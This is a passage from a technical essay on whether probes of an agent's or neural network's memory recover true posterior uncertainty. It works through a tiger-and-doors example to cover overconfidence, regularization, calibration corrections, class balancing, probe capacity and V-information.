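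| Samples per feature | Slope inflation | How often an output of 0.9 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.168 | about 81% |
| 5 | 1.499 | about 70% |

The theory assumes independent, normally distributed features, which an agent's memory won't have. But the bias was the same in a simulation with features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2, so it probably doesn't depend much on the normal distribution.

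Overconfidence persists even with many samples per feature. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied unregularized logistic regression when the model is correct and the number of samples n is much larger than the number of features d. They proved that, when n and d are both large, every output above 0.5 is too high by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. In simulations with 100 features, they found overconfidence at every ratio they tried, from 4 to 100 samples per feature. At 20 samples per feature, their formulas imply that an output of 0.85 is right just under 80% of the time.

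In textbook theory, the number of features stays fixed as the sample size n grows, so the calibration error is about as likely to be positive as negative. With many features, however, the noise in the individual weights adds up to a consistent bias.

Bai and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident on the real labels. They then generated new labels from the fitted model itself, so that a logistic regression had exactly the right form, and the overconfidence got worse. An overconfident probe is therefore not a sign that p(s | m) has a shape the probe can't represent. (Overconfidence isn't a mathematical necessity either. By replacing the logistic function with a specially designed curve, they produced slight underconfidence for outputs between 0.5 and 0.51.)

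### The advantage of exact posteriors

Training a probe on true states or on exact posteriors gives the same result with unlimited data, but exact posteriors are less noisy targets when data are limited. In the ten-visit example, a table trained on exact posteriors is correct after one visit.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, prove a general version of this. Distillation means training a student model on the output probabilities of a teacher model instead of on labels. They consider an ideal teacher that outputs the true class probabilities. For any fixed student, the average loss on a sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss with either kind of target, but its variance is never higher with the true probabilities. In the terms used here, the law of total variance gives

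variance of label loss = variance of posterior loss + average variance of label loss within a history

The last term is the noise from sampling one true state from the posterior. At m = 1, a probe that outputs 0.85 has a label loss of 0.163 when the tiger is on the left and 1.897 when it is on the right, so the standard deviation of the loss is 0.62 nats. Its loss against the exact posterior is always 0.423.

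Using exact posteriors as targets saves fewer samples when the memory has lost information. When the agent that listens twice remembers only that the second growl came from the left, the exact posteriors vary around the 0.85 that the probe has to learn, with a variance of 0.042, compared with 0.1275 for the true labels. Posterior targets therefore reach the same precision with about a third of the samples. They save no samples when the history determines the state, because the exact posterior is then identical to the label.

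Training on exact posteriors also keeps the weights from growing without limit when the data are separable, because the loss penalizes an output of 0.99 when the target is 0.85.

Menon and colleagues tested the idea on two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions, where they could calculate the true probabilities. They trained logistic regressions on 5 to 500 samples, running 100 trials at each size. Training on the true probabilities gave noticeably higher accuracy for small samples, and the gap narrowed as the samples grew. This setup favors posterior targets because the true log-odds are a linear function of the ten features. Ten independent samples with exact probabilities give ten linear equations for ten unknown weights, enough to recover the model exactly. The same ten samples with true labels would be linearly separable.

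*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out a gap in the argument, because a less variable loss does not by itself explain why the student becomes more accurate. This objection matters less for a probe of uncertainty, since the aim is to estimate the probabilities and the ten-visit example shows directly how less noisy targets help.

In practice, researchers often have to approximate the posterior, for example with a particle filter. Menon and colleagues bound the error in the student's estimated loss by two terms. One is a variance that shrinks as 1/n, and the other depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones and doesn't shrink with more data. With enough data, true labels will therefore be better training targets than a biased approximation to the posterior.

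They also found that a more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they trained teacher networks with 8 to 56 layers. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, as measured by test loss and calibration error. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, also concludes that the quality of the teacher's probabilities matters more than its accuracy. Researchers comparing approximate filters should likewise judge them by their log loss on true states, not by how often their most probable state is right.

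Repeated sampling can sometimes provide softer targets. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fits linear probes to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. The target is either a single right-or-wrong label or the share of correct answers over 50 attempts, grouped into bins. Before binning, the share has a fiftieth of the single label's sampling variance. A researcher could do something similar for hidden states by drawing many simulated states consistent with the same history, which approximates the Bayes filter.

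### Weight penalties and early stopping

Most researchers regularize their probes, usually by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss. This keeps the weights finite even when the data are separable. If the penalty does not apply to the offset, a very large λ makes the probe output the base rate (the overall frequency of each state) for every input. A smaller λ gives a probe between this constant and the unregularized fit.

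The tiger problem shows the cost. Suppose the agent listens once, so that m is 1 or −1, and the probe is a logistic regression with one weight w and no offset. With unlimited data, the penalized loss is lowest where

σ(w) + λw = 0.85

and σ is the logistic function. The table gives the solutions.

| Penalty λ | Weight w | Output at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.735 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
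| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.74 |

More data won't move the output from 0.74 to 0.85, because the penalty has changed the optimum. The probe recovers p(s | m) only if the penalty on the average loss shrinks as n grows, which happens automatically in software that adds a fixed penalty to the sum of the losses.

A penalty also shrinks the weights on low-variance features more than those on high-variance ones. In a linear regression on uncorrelated features, it multiplies the weight on a feature with variance v by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.1, a feature with a variance of 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 9%. If the agent stores a fact about the hidden state in small variations of its memory, a penalized probe may barely use it. The decoded distribution then looks as if the agent had forgotten the fact, even though its memory still contains it. Standardizing the features, as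 *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* does, removes differences in scale between individual features but not between directions that combine several of them.

Early stopping has a similar effect. A probe that starts with zero weights at first gives every memory the same output, and its outputs spread out as the weights grow. Stopping early leaves the outputs closer together than a full fit would. Researchers usually stop where validation loss is lowest.

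*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping at the epoch with the lowest total loss is a compromise between two parts of the expected loss, calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible relabeling of the outputs, so it measures how well the outputs discriminate between states, regardless of their numerical values. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither.

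The same conflict arises for weight penalties in logistic regression. Berta and colleagues analyzed a case with 2,000 samples and 1,000 features, in which even the best classifier would be wrong 10% of the time. They proposed choosing the penalty for refinement alone and then correcting the calibration. In theory this lowers the cross-entropy by 2% in that case, and by up to 25% in others. Calibration tends to reach its best value before refinement does when most features are about equally informative, and after it when a few good features are mixed with many poor ones. An agent's memory could be of either kind, so a researcher can't assume which way early stopping errs.

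### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a probe's calibration after training. It raises each output probability to a power β and rescales the results to sum to one. A β below 1 makes the outputs less extreme. The researcher chooses the β that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A small held-out set is often enough because β is the only parameter to fit.

Berta and colleagues prove that the right β completely removes a linear classifier's calibration error when the two classes are equally common and have normal distributions with the same covariance. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an offset.

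The correction does not reduce the refinement error. In Sur and Candès's simulation with five samples per feature, a β of about 0.38 would calibrate the output of 0.9 by changing it to 0.70, the correct frequency. But the fitted weights still point in a somewhat wrong direction, so memories with very different posteriors share the same output, and 0.70 is wrong for most of them. By the same calculation as before, about two thirds of these memories have a true p(s | m) between 0.46 and 0.90.

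Temperature scaling with a single β also can't correct errors that differ between parts of the environment. Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 throughout a maze, and is right 80% of the time in the corridors and 100% of the time in the rooms. If the agent spends equal time in each, the probe is right 90% of the time overall, so temperature scaling changes nothing.

Recent work on language models suggests that raw probe outputs often need correction. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that its linear probes made systematically biased predictions. Isotonic regression, which replaces each output with the value of a fitted increasing function, largely removed the bias. This method is more flexible than temperature scaling and easier to overfit on a small held-out set.

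Other probes have needed no correction. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) of at most 0.010 for two probes on four kinds of text. The paper calls this analysis small-scale. The task may also be easier than recovering posterior uncertainty, which requires accurate intermediate probabilities. A probe that can nearly always tell machine text from human text is calibrated when its outputs are close to 0 or 1.

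Sample size may partly explain why studies disagree about more flexible probes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples per domain. Linear probes had the best calibration, and networks with one or two hidden layers did substantially worse in every domain, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), two-layer probes performed no differently from linear ones.

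### Class balancing

Researchers often balance their training data so that each state is equally common. This keeps a probe from ignoring rare states, but it changes the posterior that the probe estimates. By Bayes' rule,

p(s | m) = p(m | s) p(s) / p(m)

Balancing doesn't change p(m | s), but it replaces the natural frequency p(s) with a training frequency r(s). A perfect probe's output is then proportional to p(m | s) r(s).

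Suppose a door in the environment is open 2% of the time, and a certain memory m is ten times as likely when the door is open as when it is closed. The memory raises the odds that the door is open from 2 to 98 to 20 to 98, so p(open | m) is 0.17. In balanced data the odds start at 1 to 1, and the same memory raises them to 10 to 1, so the probe outputs 0.91. A researcher who forgot about the balancing would conclude that the door is very likely open given the agent's memory.

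The forum post *model scores is a questionable concept* describes a real case in which someone balanced the input data and the average prediction was far above the true rate. The poster at first concluded that the outputs weren't probabilities, but later thought this was a mistake. On the account given here, the outputs were probabilities for a different population.

Richard and Lippmann's correction undoes the balancing by reweighting each output by p(s)/r(s). For two states, this subtracts a constant from the log-odds (3.89 in the door example), so it changes a logistic regression's offset but not its weights.

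The correction requires the natural frequencies, which the researcher may not know for a new environment. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) showed how to estimate them from unlabeled data with the EM algorithm. The method starts with the training frequencies and corrects the output for every new memory. The average corrected output for each state becomes the new estimate of its frequency, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

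In the tiger problem, suppose the probe learned from games with even odds, but in the new games the tiger is on the left 80% of the time. The researcher can estimate this frequency without seeing the true states in the new games. After one listen, 71% of the growls come from the left, so the probe's average output for "left" is 0.71 × 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.15 = 0.647, which is the first estimate of the frequency. Correcting the outputs with this estimate and averaging again gives 0.719, then 0.754, and the estimates converge to 0.8.

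Saerens and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the adjusted outputs always classified more accurately than the original outputs when the class frequencies had changed. The method requires a probe that is already calibrated on its training population. If the probe is overconfident, the estimated frequencies will generally be wrong.

### Data from another policy

Correcting for state frequencies doesn't help when a new policy changes p(m | s). The same memory can then come from a different mix of histories.

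Suppose an agent opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and a researcher reads a part of its memory that holds only the last growl. When that growl came from the left, the tiger is on the left 85% of the time overall. This frequency is 97% when the agent is about to open a door, having heard two more growls from the left than from the right, and 78% when it is about to listen again, with a difference of only 0 or 1.

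A probe trained only on moments before another listen will correctly learn to output 0.78, but it will be severely underconfident at moments before a door opens. Correcting for state frequencies would leave the output at 0.78, because the tiger is on the left half the time in both populations.

The safest solution is to train the probe on data from the policy and the moments that the researcher wants to describe. If that isn't possible but she knows each policy's action probabilities, she can weight the old samples. The weight of a history is the product, over its steps, of the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. The environment's probabilities cancel. Weighting again reduces the effective sample size, because a few samples can receive almost all the weight when histories are long. It also can't supply histories that the old policy never produced.

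A shift in the population can also reduce how well a probe discriminates. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on language-model activations for medical questions in textbook style, then tested them on the same task in three other writing styles. AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.095 on average. The study also tested temperature-like corrections fitted on held-out textbook questions, but these can't restore the lost AUROC because increasing functions don't reorder cases.

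### Loss and calibration as functions of n

To find out how much of a probe's error comes from limited data, a researcher can fit the probe to samples of increasing size and plot the held-out loss and calibration error against training set size. She should add whole episodes at a time and choose the regularization penalty again for each size.

If the d/(2n) formula applies, the loss is linear in 1/n and can be extrapolated to an infinite sample. Suppose a probe with 100 parameters has a loss of 0.433 with 5,000 independent samples and 0.428 with 10,000. Doubling the data halves the excess loss, so the remaining excess is also 0.005 and the limit is 0.423. In the tiger problem with one remembered growl, this limit equals the conditional entropy H(S | m), so finite data accounts for all of the probe's excess loss.

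The loss is worth plotting against n both before and after temperature scaling. If the gap between the two curves closes as n grows, the overconfidence came from the small sample. If both curves flatten with a gap between them, more data won't help, and too strong a penalty is a likely cause. If they flatten close together, the probe has little overall overconfidence left to correct, but its limiting loss may still be above H(S | m) because a probe of that form can't represent p(s | m).

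## The probe's capacity and form

With unlimited data, a label-trained probe converges to the best distribution that a probe of its kind can output. This distribution equals the memory posterior p(s | m) only if the probe can represent that posterior, and a linear probe on a network's memory often can't.

### The best member of a family

A probe's family is the set of all functions it can compute, one for each setting of its parameters. The expected cross-entropy of any member is H(S | m) plus its misfit, so training with unlimited data leads to the member with the smallest misfit (assuming it finds the global minimum):

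q* = the q in the family that minimizes the average KL divergence of q(s | m) from p(s | m)

An unrestricted probe can fit each value of the memory separately. In a restricted probe, the same parameters affect many values, so a better fit at one value may mean a worse fit at another. The best compromise depends on how often each value occurs and on the loss. Cross-entropy and squared error lead to the same output for an unrestricted probe, but usually to different outputs for a restricted one.

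*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fits linear probes to a transformer trained on Mess3, the three-state process that Shai and colleagues used. The fit includes every sequence of up to eight tokens, each weighted by its probability. Without the weights, rare sequences would influence the probe as much as common ones.

### Net counts and stored posteriors

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem always listens three times. The net count m is 3 or −3 in 0.85³ + 0.15³ = 61.75% of games and 1 or −1 in the other 38.25%. The exact posterior probability of "left" is 0.85 at m = 1 and 0.9945 at m = 3.

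If the memory holds the net count m, a logistic probe with a slope of 1.735 is exact. A linear probe fitted by least squares outputs f(m) = 0.5 + wm, where the label is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and the offset is 0.5 by symmetry. The best slope w is the covariance of m with the label divided by the variance of m. When the tiger is on the left, each growl adds 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 to the count on average, so the mean count after three growls is 2.1. The tiger is on the left in half of the games, so the covariance is 2.1 / 2 = 1.05. The variance is 0.6175 × 9 + 0.3825 × 1 = 5.94. The slope is 1.05 / 5.94 = 0.177, so the probe outputs 0.677 at m = 1 and 1.03 at m = 3, which is too large to be a probability.

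Now suppose the memory holds the posterior b instead. A linear probe can copy it, so it is exact. A logistic probe outputs σ(w(b − 0.5)), again by symmetry. Its cross-entropy is lowest when the error at b = 0.85 balances the error at b = 0.9945, each weighted by its frequency and by its distance from 0.5:

0.3825 × 0.35 × (σ(0.35w) − 0.85) = 0.6175 × 0.4945 × (0.9945 − σ(0.4945w))

The solution is w ≈ 6.78, which gives outputs of 0.915 and 0.966.

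| Memory and probe | Output at m = 1 | Output at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| Net count, logistic | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| Net count, linear | 0.677 | 1.030 |
| Posterior, linear | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| Posterior, logistic | 0.915 | 0.966 |

Each of these probes has one weight and one offset, so the errors come from the probe's form and not its size. The loss also affects the logistic probe on b, which outputs 0.89 and 0.95 when trained with squared error.

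The effect of the population is larger. If the agent listens only once per game, the linear probe on the net count has a slope of 0.35 and correctly outputs 0.85 at m = 1. With two more listens per game, its output at m = 1 drops to 0.677, although the posterior there is still 0.85.

A probe with a high R² can still give inaccurate probabilities. The linear probe on the net count explains 94% of the variance in the exact posterior, but it is off by 0.17 in 38% of games. It also sometimes outputs 1.03, and clipping that to 1 would make its expected cross-entropy infinite, because the tiger is occasionally on the other side.

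### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a given family can extract. They write the family as V and require that its members be able to ignore their input. In the notation used here, their definitions are

H_V(S | m) = the lowest expected value of −ln q(s | m) for any q in V

I_V(m → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | m)

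where H_V(S) is the lowest loss of a member that ignores the memory. In the tiger problem with even odds, H_V(S) is ln 2, or 0.693. The difference I_V is the V-information. If V contains every possible function, it equals the ordinary mutual information. Enlarging V can lower H_V(S | m) but never raise it.

Xu and colleagues also show that R² is a special case of V-information. If V contains Gaussians of fixed variance centered on linear predictions, the V-information is R² times the variance of the target. The R² of a linear regression therefore measures what this particular family can extract.

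The two tiger memories contain the same mutual information about the tiger's position, 0.693 − 0.183 = 0.511 nats, but their V-information depends on the family. (The linear column is in squared-error units, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

| Memory | Logistic family | Linear family |
|---|---|---|
| Net count | 0.511 | 0.186 |
| Posterior | 0.490 | 0.198 |

A researcher using logistic probes would conclude that the net count is more informative, while one using linear probes would conclude the opposite.

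Converting b into log-odds raises the logistic V-information from 0.490 to 0.511. A calculation can add V-information by making existing information easier to read, although it can't add mutual information. Xu and colleagues give encryption as an extreme example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, but a language classifier can extract almost nothing from it.

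They prefer V-information to mutual information partly because it is easier to estimate from samples. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. For a linear family in which the inputs, targets and parameters all have length at most 1, the bound is about 0.3 nats with 10,000 samples at 90% confidence, which is more than half the information in the tiger example. The bound is loose, and in practice the error will usually be much smaller.

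*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information.

### A weak probe looks like a forgetful agent

The lowest loss in a family V splits into the same three terms as any other probe loss:

H_V(S | m) = H(S | history) + I(S; history | m) + smallest misfit in V

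A probe family that is too weak therefore raises the loss in the same way as a memory that has lost information. For example, suppose the agent stands between the two doors, turns at random to face one of them, and listens once. It stores u, which is 1 if it faces left and −1 if it faces right, and v, which is 1 if the growl comes from in front and −1 if it comes from behind. The growl came from the left exactly when the product uv is 1, so the memory has lost no information about which side it came from.

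A logistic probe cannot extract any information about the tiger's position from this memory, because its log-odds have the form w₁u + w₂v + c and neither u nor v alone is related to that position. Its best output is always 0.5. A network with a small hidden layer can represent the product uv and correctly output 0.85 or 0.15.

| Memory | Probe | Information loss | Misfit | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
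| u and v | Logistic | 0 | 0.270 | 0.693 |
| Empty | Any, fully trained | 0.270 | 0 | 0.693 |
| u and v | One hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 0.423 |

As in the two-listen game, comparison with the exact posterior can't separate the first two rows.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, make the same point about language models. A probe can reach a low loss because the representation is rich or because the probe has learned the task well, and researchers can't compute the mutual information or the misfit directly.

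Calibration doesn't separate the cases either. The outputs of 0.5 in the table are calibrated, since the tiger is on the left half the time. If any probe is perfectly calibrated, its loss is H(S | q(m)), the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only its output. Its misfit is then

H(S | q(m)) − H(S | m) = I(S; m | q(m))

A weak probe discards some of the information in the memory. If the probe is calibrated, its outputs and labels are exactly the same as those of a perfect probe on a memory that holds less information, so no statistic computed from outputs and labels alone can distinguish the two cases.

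### When restricted probes are calibrated

For almost any linear or softmax probe, the average output for each state equals that state's frequency in the training data. This holds if the probe has an offset with no penalty, because changing the offset would otherwise reduce the loss. The averages can match even if the probe is wrong about every individual memory.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that minimizing a proper loss over a restricted family does not guarantee full calibration. Their example has one input x and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and in class 1 it is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 for x < −1, 0.5 for −1 < x < 1, and 1 for x > 1. The best logistic regression has a slope of about 1.45, so its output rises smoothly from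 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1. But class 1 occurs half the time at every output between those two values, and always at outputs above 0.81.

For two classes, Błasiok and colleagues show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output can lower its expected loss. If an output of 0.677 is right 85% of the time, a function that changes 0.677 to 0.85 lowers the loss. If every output already matches its frequency, any change would raise the loss, because the loss is strictly proper.

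They also prove an approximate version for squared error, using the smooth calibration error. For output f and label y, this is the largest value of E[(y − f)η(f)] over all functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. If the best gently varying correction lowers the squared error by g, the smooth calibration error is between g/2 and √g. For example, if the best correction lowers the squared error by only 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

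A trained probe meets the condition if its family already includes these corrections. Logistic regression fails because its log-odds must be linear in the memory, so it cannot apply a nonlinear correction to its own output. A deep network can apply one with an extra layer, and Błasiok and colleagues suggest this as an informal explanation for why many modern networks are well calibrated. Their argument concerns the loss on new data, so it does not apply to a large probe that has overfitted a small sample.

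In the tiger problem, correcting the output completely fixes both mismatched probes, since each output comes from a single value of the memory. The correction would change 0.677 to 0.85 and 1.03 to 0.995. But the logistic probe on u and v satisfies the condition by giving the same output for every memory, so no correction can help it.

### Speech models and the middle-layer peak

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, measured how much linear probes miss in XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. They trained probes to identify which of 76 words a short recording contained. A probe's loss gives an estimate of the mutual information between the word and a layer's activations, and in theory this estimate is too low by the probe's misfit.

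The linear probe's estimate was highest in the middle layers. The true information never grows from one layer to the next, so the estimate can't be tracking it accurately. Choi and colleagues also fitted stronger probes. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units gave higher estimates than the linear probe. Fine-tuning all the layers above the probed one, which treats the rest of the model as part of the probe, gave even higher estimates. The later layers had kept much of the information about the words, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't decode.

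The peak depended on the task. It didn't appear when the probes identified 99 phonemes, and it faded as the researchers removed rarer words. In some early layers, fine-tuning gave slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe but a higher information estimate, so ranking probes by accuracy may give the wrong order.

Choi and colleagues also prove a bound on a linear probe's error that shrinks as the margin between two classes grows. The bound requires the classes to be linearly separable, so each memory must determine its label. It therefore doesn't cover memories like m = 1 in the tiger problem, where the correct output is 0.85.

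### Probabilities or log-probabilities

A softmax probe suits a memory that stores log-probabilities, and a linear probe suits one that stores probabilities. There is some theoretical and experimental evidence for each kind of memory, depending on the network.

*Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* (2025) tested recurrent networks whose memory changes linearly from step to step, followed by a softmax. These networks predicted sequences almost as well as the Bayes filter, whether their weights were designed by hand or trained on data. The trained networks also developed low-dimensional representations of the hidden-state probabilities without seeing the states. Since the softmax turns sums into probabilities, this suggests that such memories hold something close to log-probabilities.

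Zhao and colleagues explain why this works when states change almost deterministically. Otherwise it is only approximate, as an example with a moving tiger shows. Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each growl. When the odds are near even, the prediction step of the Bayes filter keeps 80% of the log-odds. After a long run of growls from the left, the exact log-odds level off at about 3.74, and the prediction step keeps only 54% of them. A linear memory with one number must keep the same share in both cases, so it can't match the filter exactly.

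Zhao and colleagues also propose a linear memory, the adaptive logit filter, that keeps a moving average of the evidence. When transitions are nearly deterministic, the error rate of its most probable state is within a constant factor of the Bayes filter's. However, its probabilities can be underconfident. In the tiger problem, each growl contributes 1.735 or −1.735 to the average, so the average never exceeds 1.735. Applying a softmax directly to it therefore never gives a probability above 0.85, however many growls the agent hears. A label-trained softmax probe could correct the scale by learning a larger weight.

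The form of a memory can also affect how well a network uses it. Zhao and colleagues trained agents to move around a ring of 12 positions with noisy beacons. Agents that received the exact filter's raw logarithms learned slowly and inconsistently. Agents that received the same values after a softmax had the best returns in the experiment.

For transformers, Shai and colleagues fitted linear maps to probabilities and found a close match. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this to off-the-shelf language models that read sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Its linear probes, trained on 1,000 positions and tested on 4,000, predicted the exact posteriors better than they predicted shuffled or random ones. For Mess3, however, the posterior is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so a linear probe can't distinguish a network that tracks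 the hidden state from one that tracks only those probabilities.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows that under certain conditions, a language model's final representation is approximately a linear function of the log posterior over the hidden concepts behind a text. The approximation improves as the text and its next token together leave less uncertainty about those concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a similar result when the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. These theorems therefore support softmax probes least when there is posterior uncertainty to recover.

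The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. A model that predicts the next token with a softmax needs the logarithms of the token probabilities in its last layer, and these generally differ from both the posterior and its logarithm. In the tiger problem, the probability that the next growl comes from the left is 0.15 + 0.7b, and its log-odds are 1.07 at m = 1 and 1.70 at m = 3. If a network stored only these log-odds, a linear probe would explain 99.8% of the variance in the exact posterior after three listens, but it would output 0.82 at m = 1 and 1.01 at m = 3. A logistic probe trained on labels would output 0.91 and 0.97. An almost perfect linear fit is therefore weak evidence that the network stores the probabilities themselves.

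*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which studies transformers trained on games of chance, argues that a linear probe can recover the log-likelihood ratio of two hypotheses from the residual stream. It also argues that a linear probe can recover predictions if the residual stream stores a linear transform of the posterior. Both arguments are correct under their own assumptions, but reading the posterior requires a different probe in each case.

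### Sweeps over families

A researcher who doesn't know how the memory stores its information can fit a linear, a softmax and a multilayer probe and compare them. The multilayer probe can approximate the mapping needed for either form of storage, but it overfits more easily and may do the inference itself. With two hidden states, a simpler alternative to the multilayer probe is to fit a linear score and then an increasing curve that converts the score to a probability. This recovers the posterior exactly whether the memory stores the net count or the posterior itself, but it still fails on u and v.

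The sweep is most useful for bounding information loss. No probe can have an expected loss below H(S | m), so the lowest loss in the sweep is an upper bound on H(S | m), apart from sampling error. (The researcher should measure it on fresh data, because the best of many probes on one test set is partly lucky.) If she also has the exact posterior, she can subtract the ideal observer's loss:

0 ≤ I(S; history | m) ≤ lowest loss − H(S | history)

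For the agent that stores u and v, the logistic probe shows only that the information loss is between 0 and 0.270 nats. The probe with a hidden layer lowers the upper limit to zero, so all of the logistic probe's excess loss was misfit.

A larger probe cannot improve on a simple one that already reaches the ideal observer's loss. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that a linear probe on BERT removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural. *Echo of Bayes* reports that probes on trained recurrent agents closely matched the exact posteriors in two environments.

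Choosing a single best probe from a sweep is harder. Zhu and Rudzicz tried more than 10,000 configurations on parts of speech in English, French and Spanish. They scored each probe by its advantage over a control with random labels and, separately, over a control with random representations. Smaller probes and probes with a little weight decay usually did better on both scores. The rank correlations between the two scores were all between 0.06 and 0.18, so the choice of score could easily change which probe ranks first. Zhu and Rudzicz say the two scores agree well because scores based on accuracy and on cross-entropy have similar correlations, but those were in the same low range.

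A sweep is also hard to interpret when larger probes stop improving while the loss is still above H(S | history). The memory may have lost the information, or it may store it in a form that none of the probes can read. For example, an encrypted memory would produce the same plateau as an empty one. A longer sweep can rule out particular encodings, but it cannot prove that the information is gone.

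## Squared error, lost moments and factored outputs

A probe loses information about uncertainty when it outputs only a summary of the distribution, such as its mean, and several distributions share that summary. This can happen even with unlimited data, an unrestricted form and a memory that retains everything.

### What a mean leaves out

Suppose an object is at −1 or +1 on a line, with equal odds. A probe trained with squared error to predict the object's position outputs the conditional mean, 0, although the object is never there. If a different memory value shows that the object is at 0, the probe again outputs 0. Both outputs are the best possible under squared error, so more data or a larger probe won't separate the two cases.

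The mean can lose information about the distribution, depending on how the researcher codes the state. If the tiger's door is −1 or +1 and the probe outputs 0.7, the probability of +1 is 0.85, because no other distribution over these two values has that mean. With three rooms coded as 1, 2 and 3, an output of 2 could mean certainty about room 2 or an even split between rooms 1 and 3. In general, the mean determines the distribution over k known states only if the codes have at least k − 1 dimensions. With one-hot codes, the mean always determines the distribution, and squared error is the Brier score.

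The mean of a continuous state can also be enough to recover the whole posterior if the posteriors differ only in their centers. In the random walks that Lambrechts and colleagues added to their environments, the variance of the exact posterior settles at about 0.62 whatever the agent observes. If the noise is normal, the mean and this variance describe the whole posterior.

A network trained with squared error can average two correct answers into a wrong one, as Bishop (1994) shows in *Mixture Density Networks*. A robot arm with two links can reach many points with its elbow either up or down. Bishop trained a network with squared error on 1,000 examples to predict the joint angles that put the arm's tip at a given point. Where both solutions existed, the network gave roughly their average, which is a straight arm, so the tip ended up at the outer edge of the arm's reach instead of at the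 target.

### What the residual adds

The law of total variance gives

Var(s) = E[Var(s | m)] + Var(E[s | m])

The first term is the average posterior variance. It equals the best probe's mean squared error, because at each memory value the labels scatter around their mean with variance Var(s | m). The second term is the variance of the best probe's output.

Suppose the object is at −1 or +1 with equal odds in half of the recorded moments, and the memory fixes it at 0 in the other half. The posterior variance is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the mean squared residual is 0.5. This is the correct average, but no single moment has a variance of 0.5. As Bishop notes, minimizing squared error gives a mean for each input but only one variance for the whole data set.

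R² is also misleading here, because a regression probe can have an R² of 0 even when the memory holds information about the object's position. The probe always outputs 0, so its R² is 0, the same as for an empty memory. But this memory distinguishes the two halves of the data, which gives it ln 2 (about 0.693) nats of information about the position.

With an imperfect probe, the residual also includes the squared error in its mean, so even the average variance comes out too high.

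### Questions that need only the mean

Some uses of a probe don't need the full posterior. If a decision's payoff is linear in the state, the posterior mean determines the expected payoff. The mean is also the best single guess under squared error. In control problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic loss, the optimal action depends on the posterior only through its mean.

The mean isn't enough for an agent that has to get within 0.5 of the object, because going to 0 always succeeds if the object is at 0 and always fails if it is at −1 or +1. The agent also can't tell from the mean whether looking first is worthwhile. Even with quadratic loss, finding out where the object is reduces the loss by 1 on average in the two-place case and by nothing when the agent already knows.

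If the researcher knows in advance which question she wants to answer, she can train the probe on it directly. In the tiger problem, a probe trained with squared error on the payoffs of opening the right-hand door outputs the expected payoff at each net count. Squared error is suitable here, even though the payoff is a single number.

### Regressing on features of the state

The same approach recovers more of the distribution. With any function f of the hidden state as the target, the best output under squared error is E[f(s) | m]. Adding s² as a second target therefore gives the variance at each memory value:

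Var(s | m) = E[s² | m] − (E[s | m])²

The variance is 1 − 0 = 1 in the two-place case and 0 when the object is at 0. If −1, 0 and +1 are the only possible positions, the two outputs determine the whole distribution, since p(+1) = (E[s² | m] + E[s | m])/2 and p(0) = 1 − E[s² | m]. With more positions, they may not. For example, an object at −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A target of s⁴ would distinguish this case from the two-place one, because its average is 4 here and 1 there.

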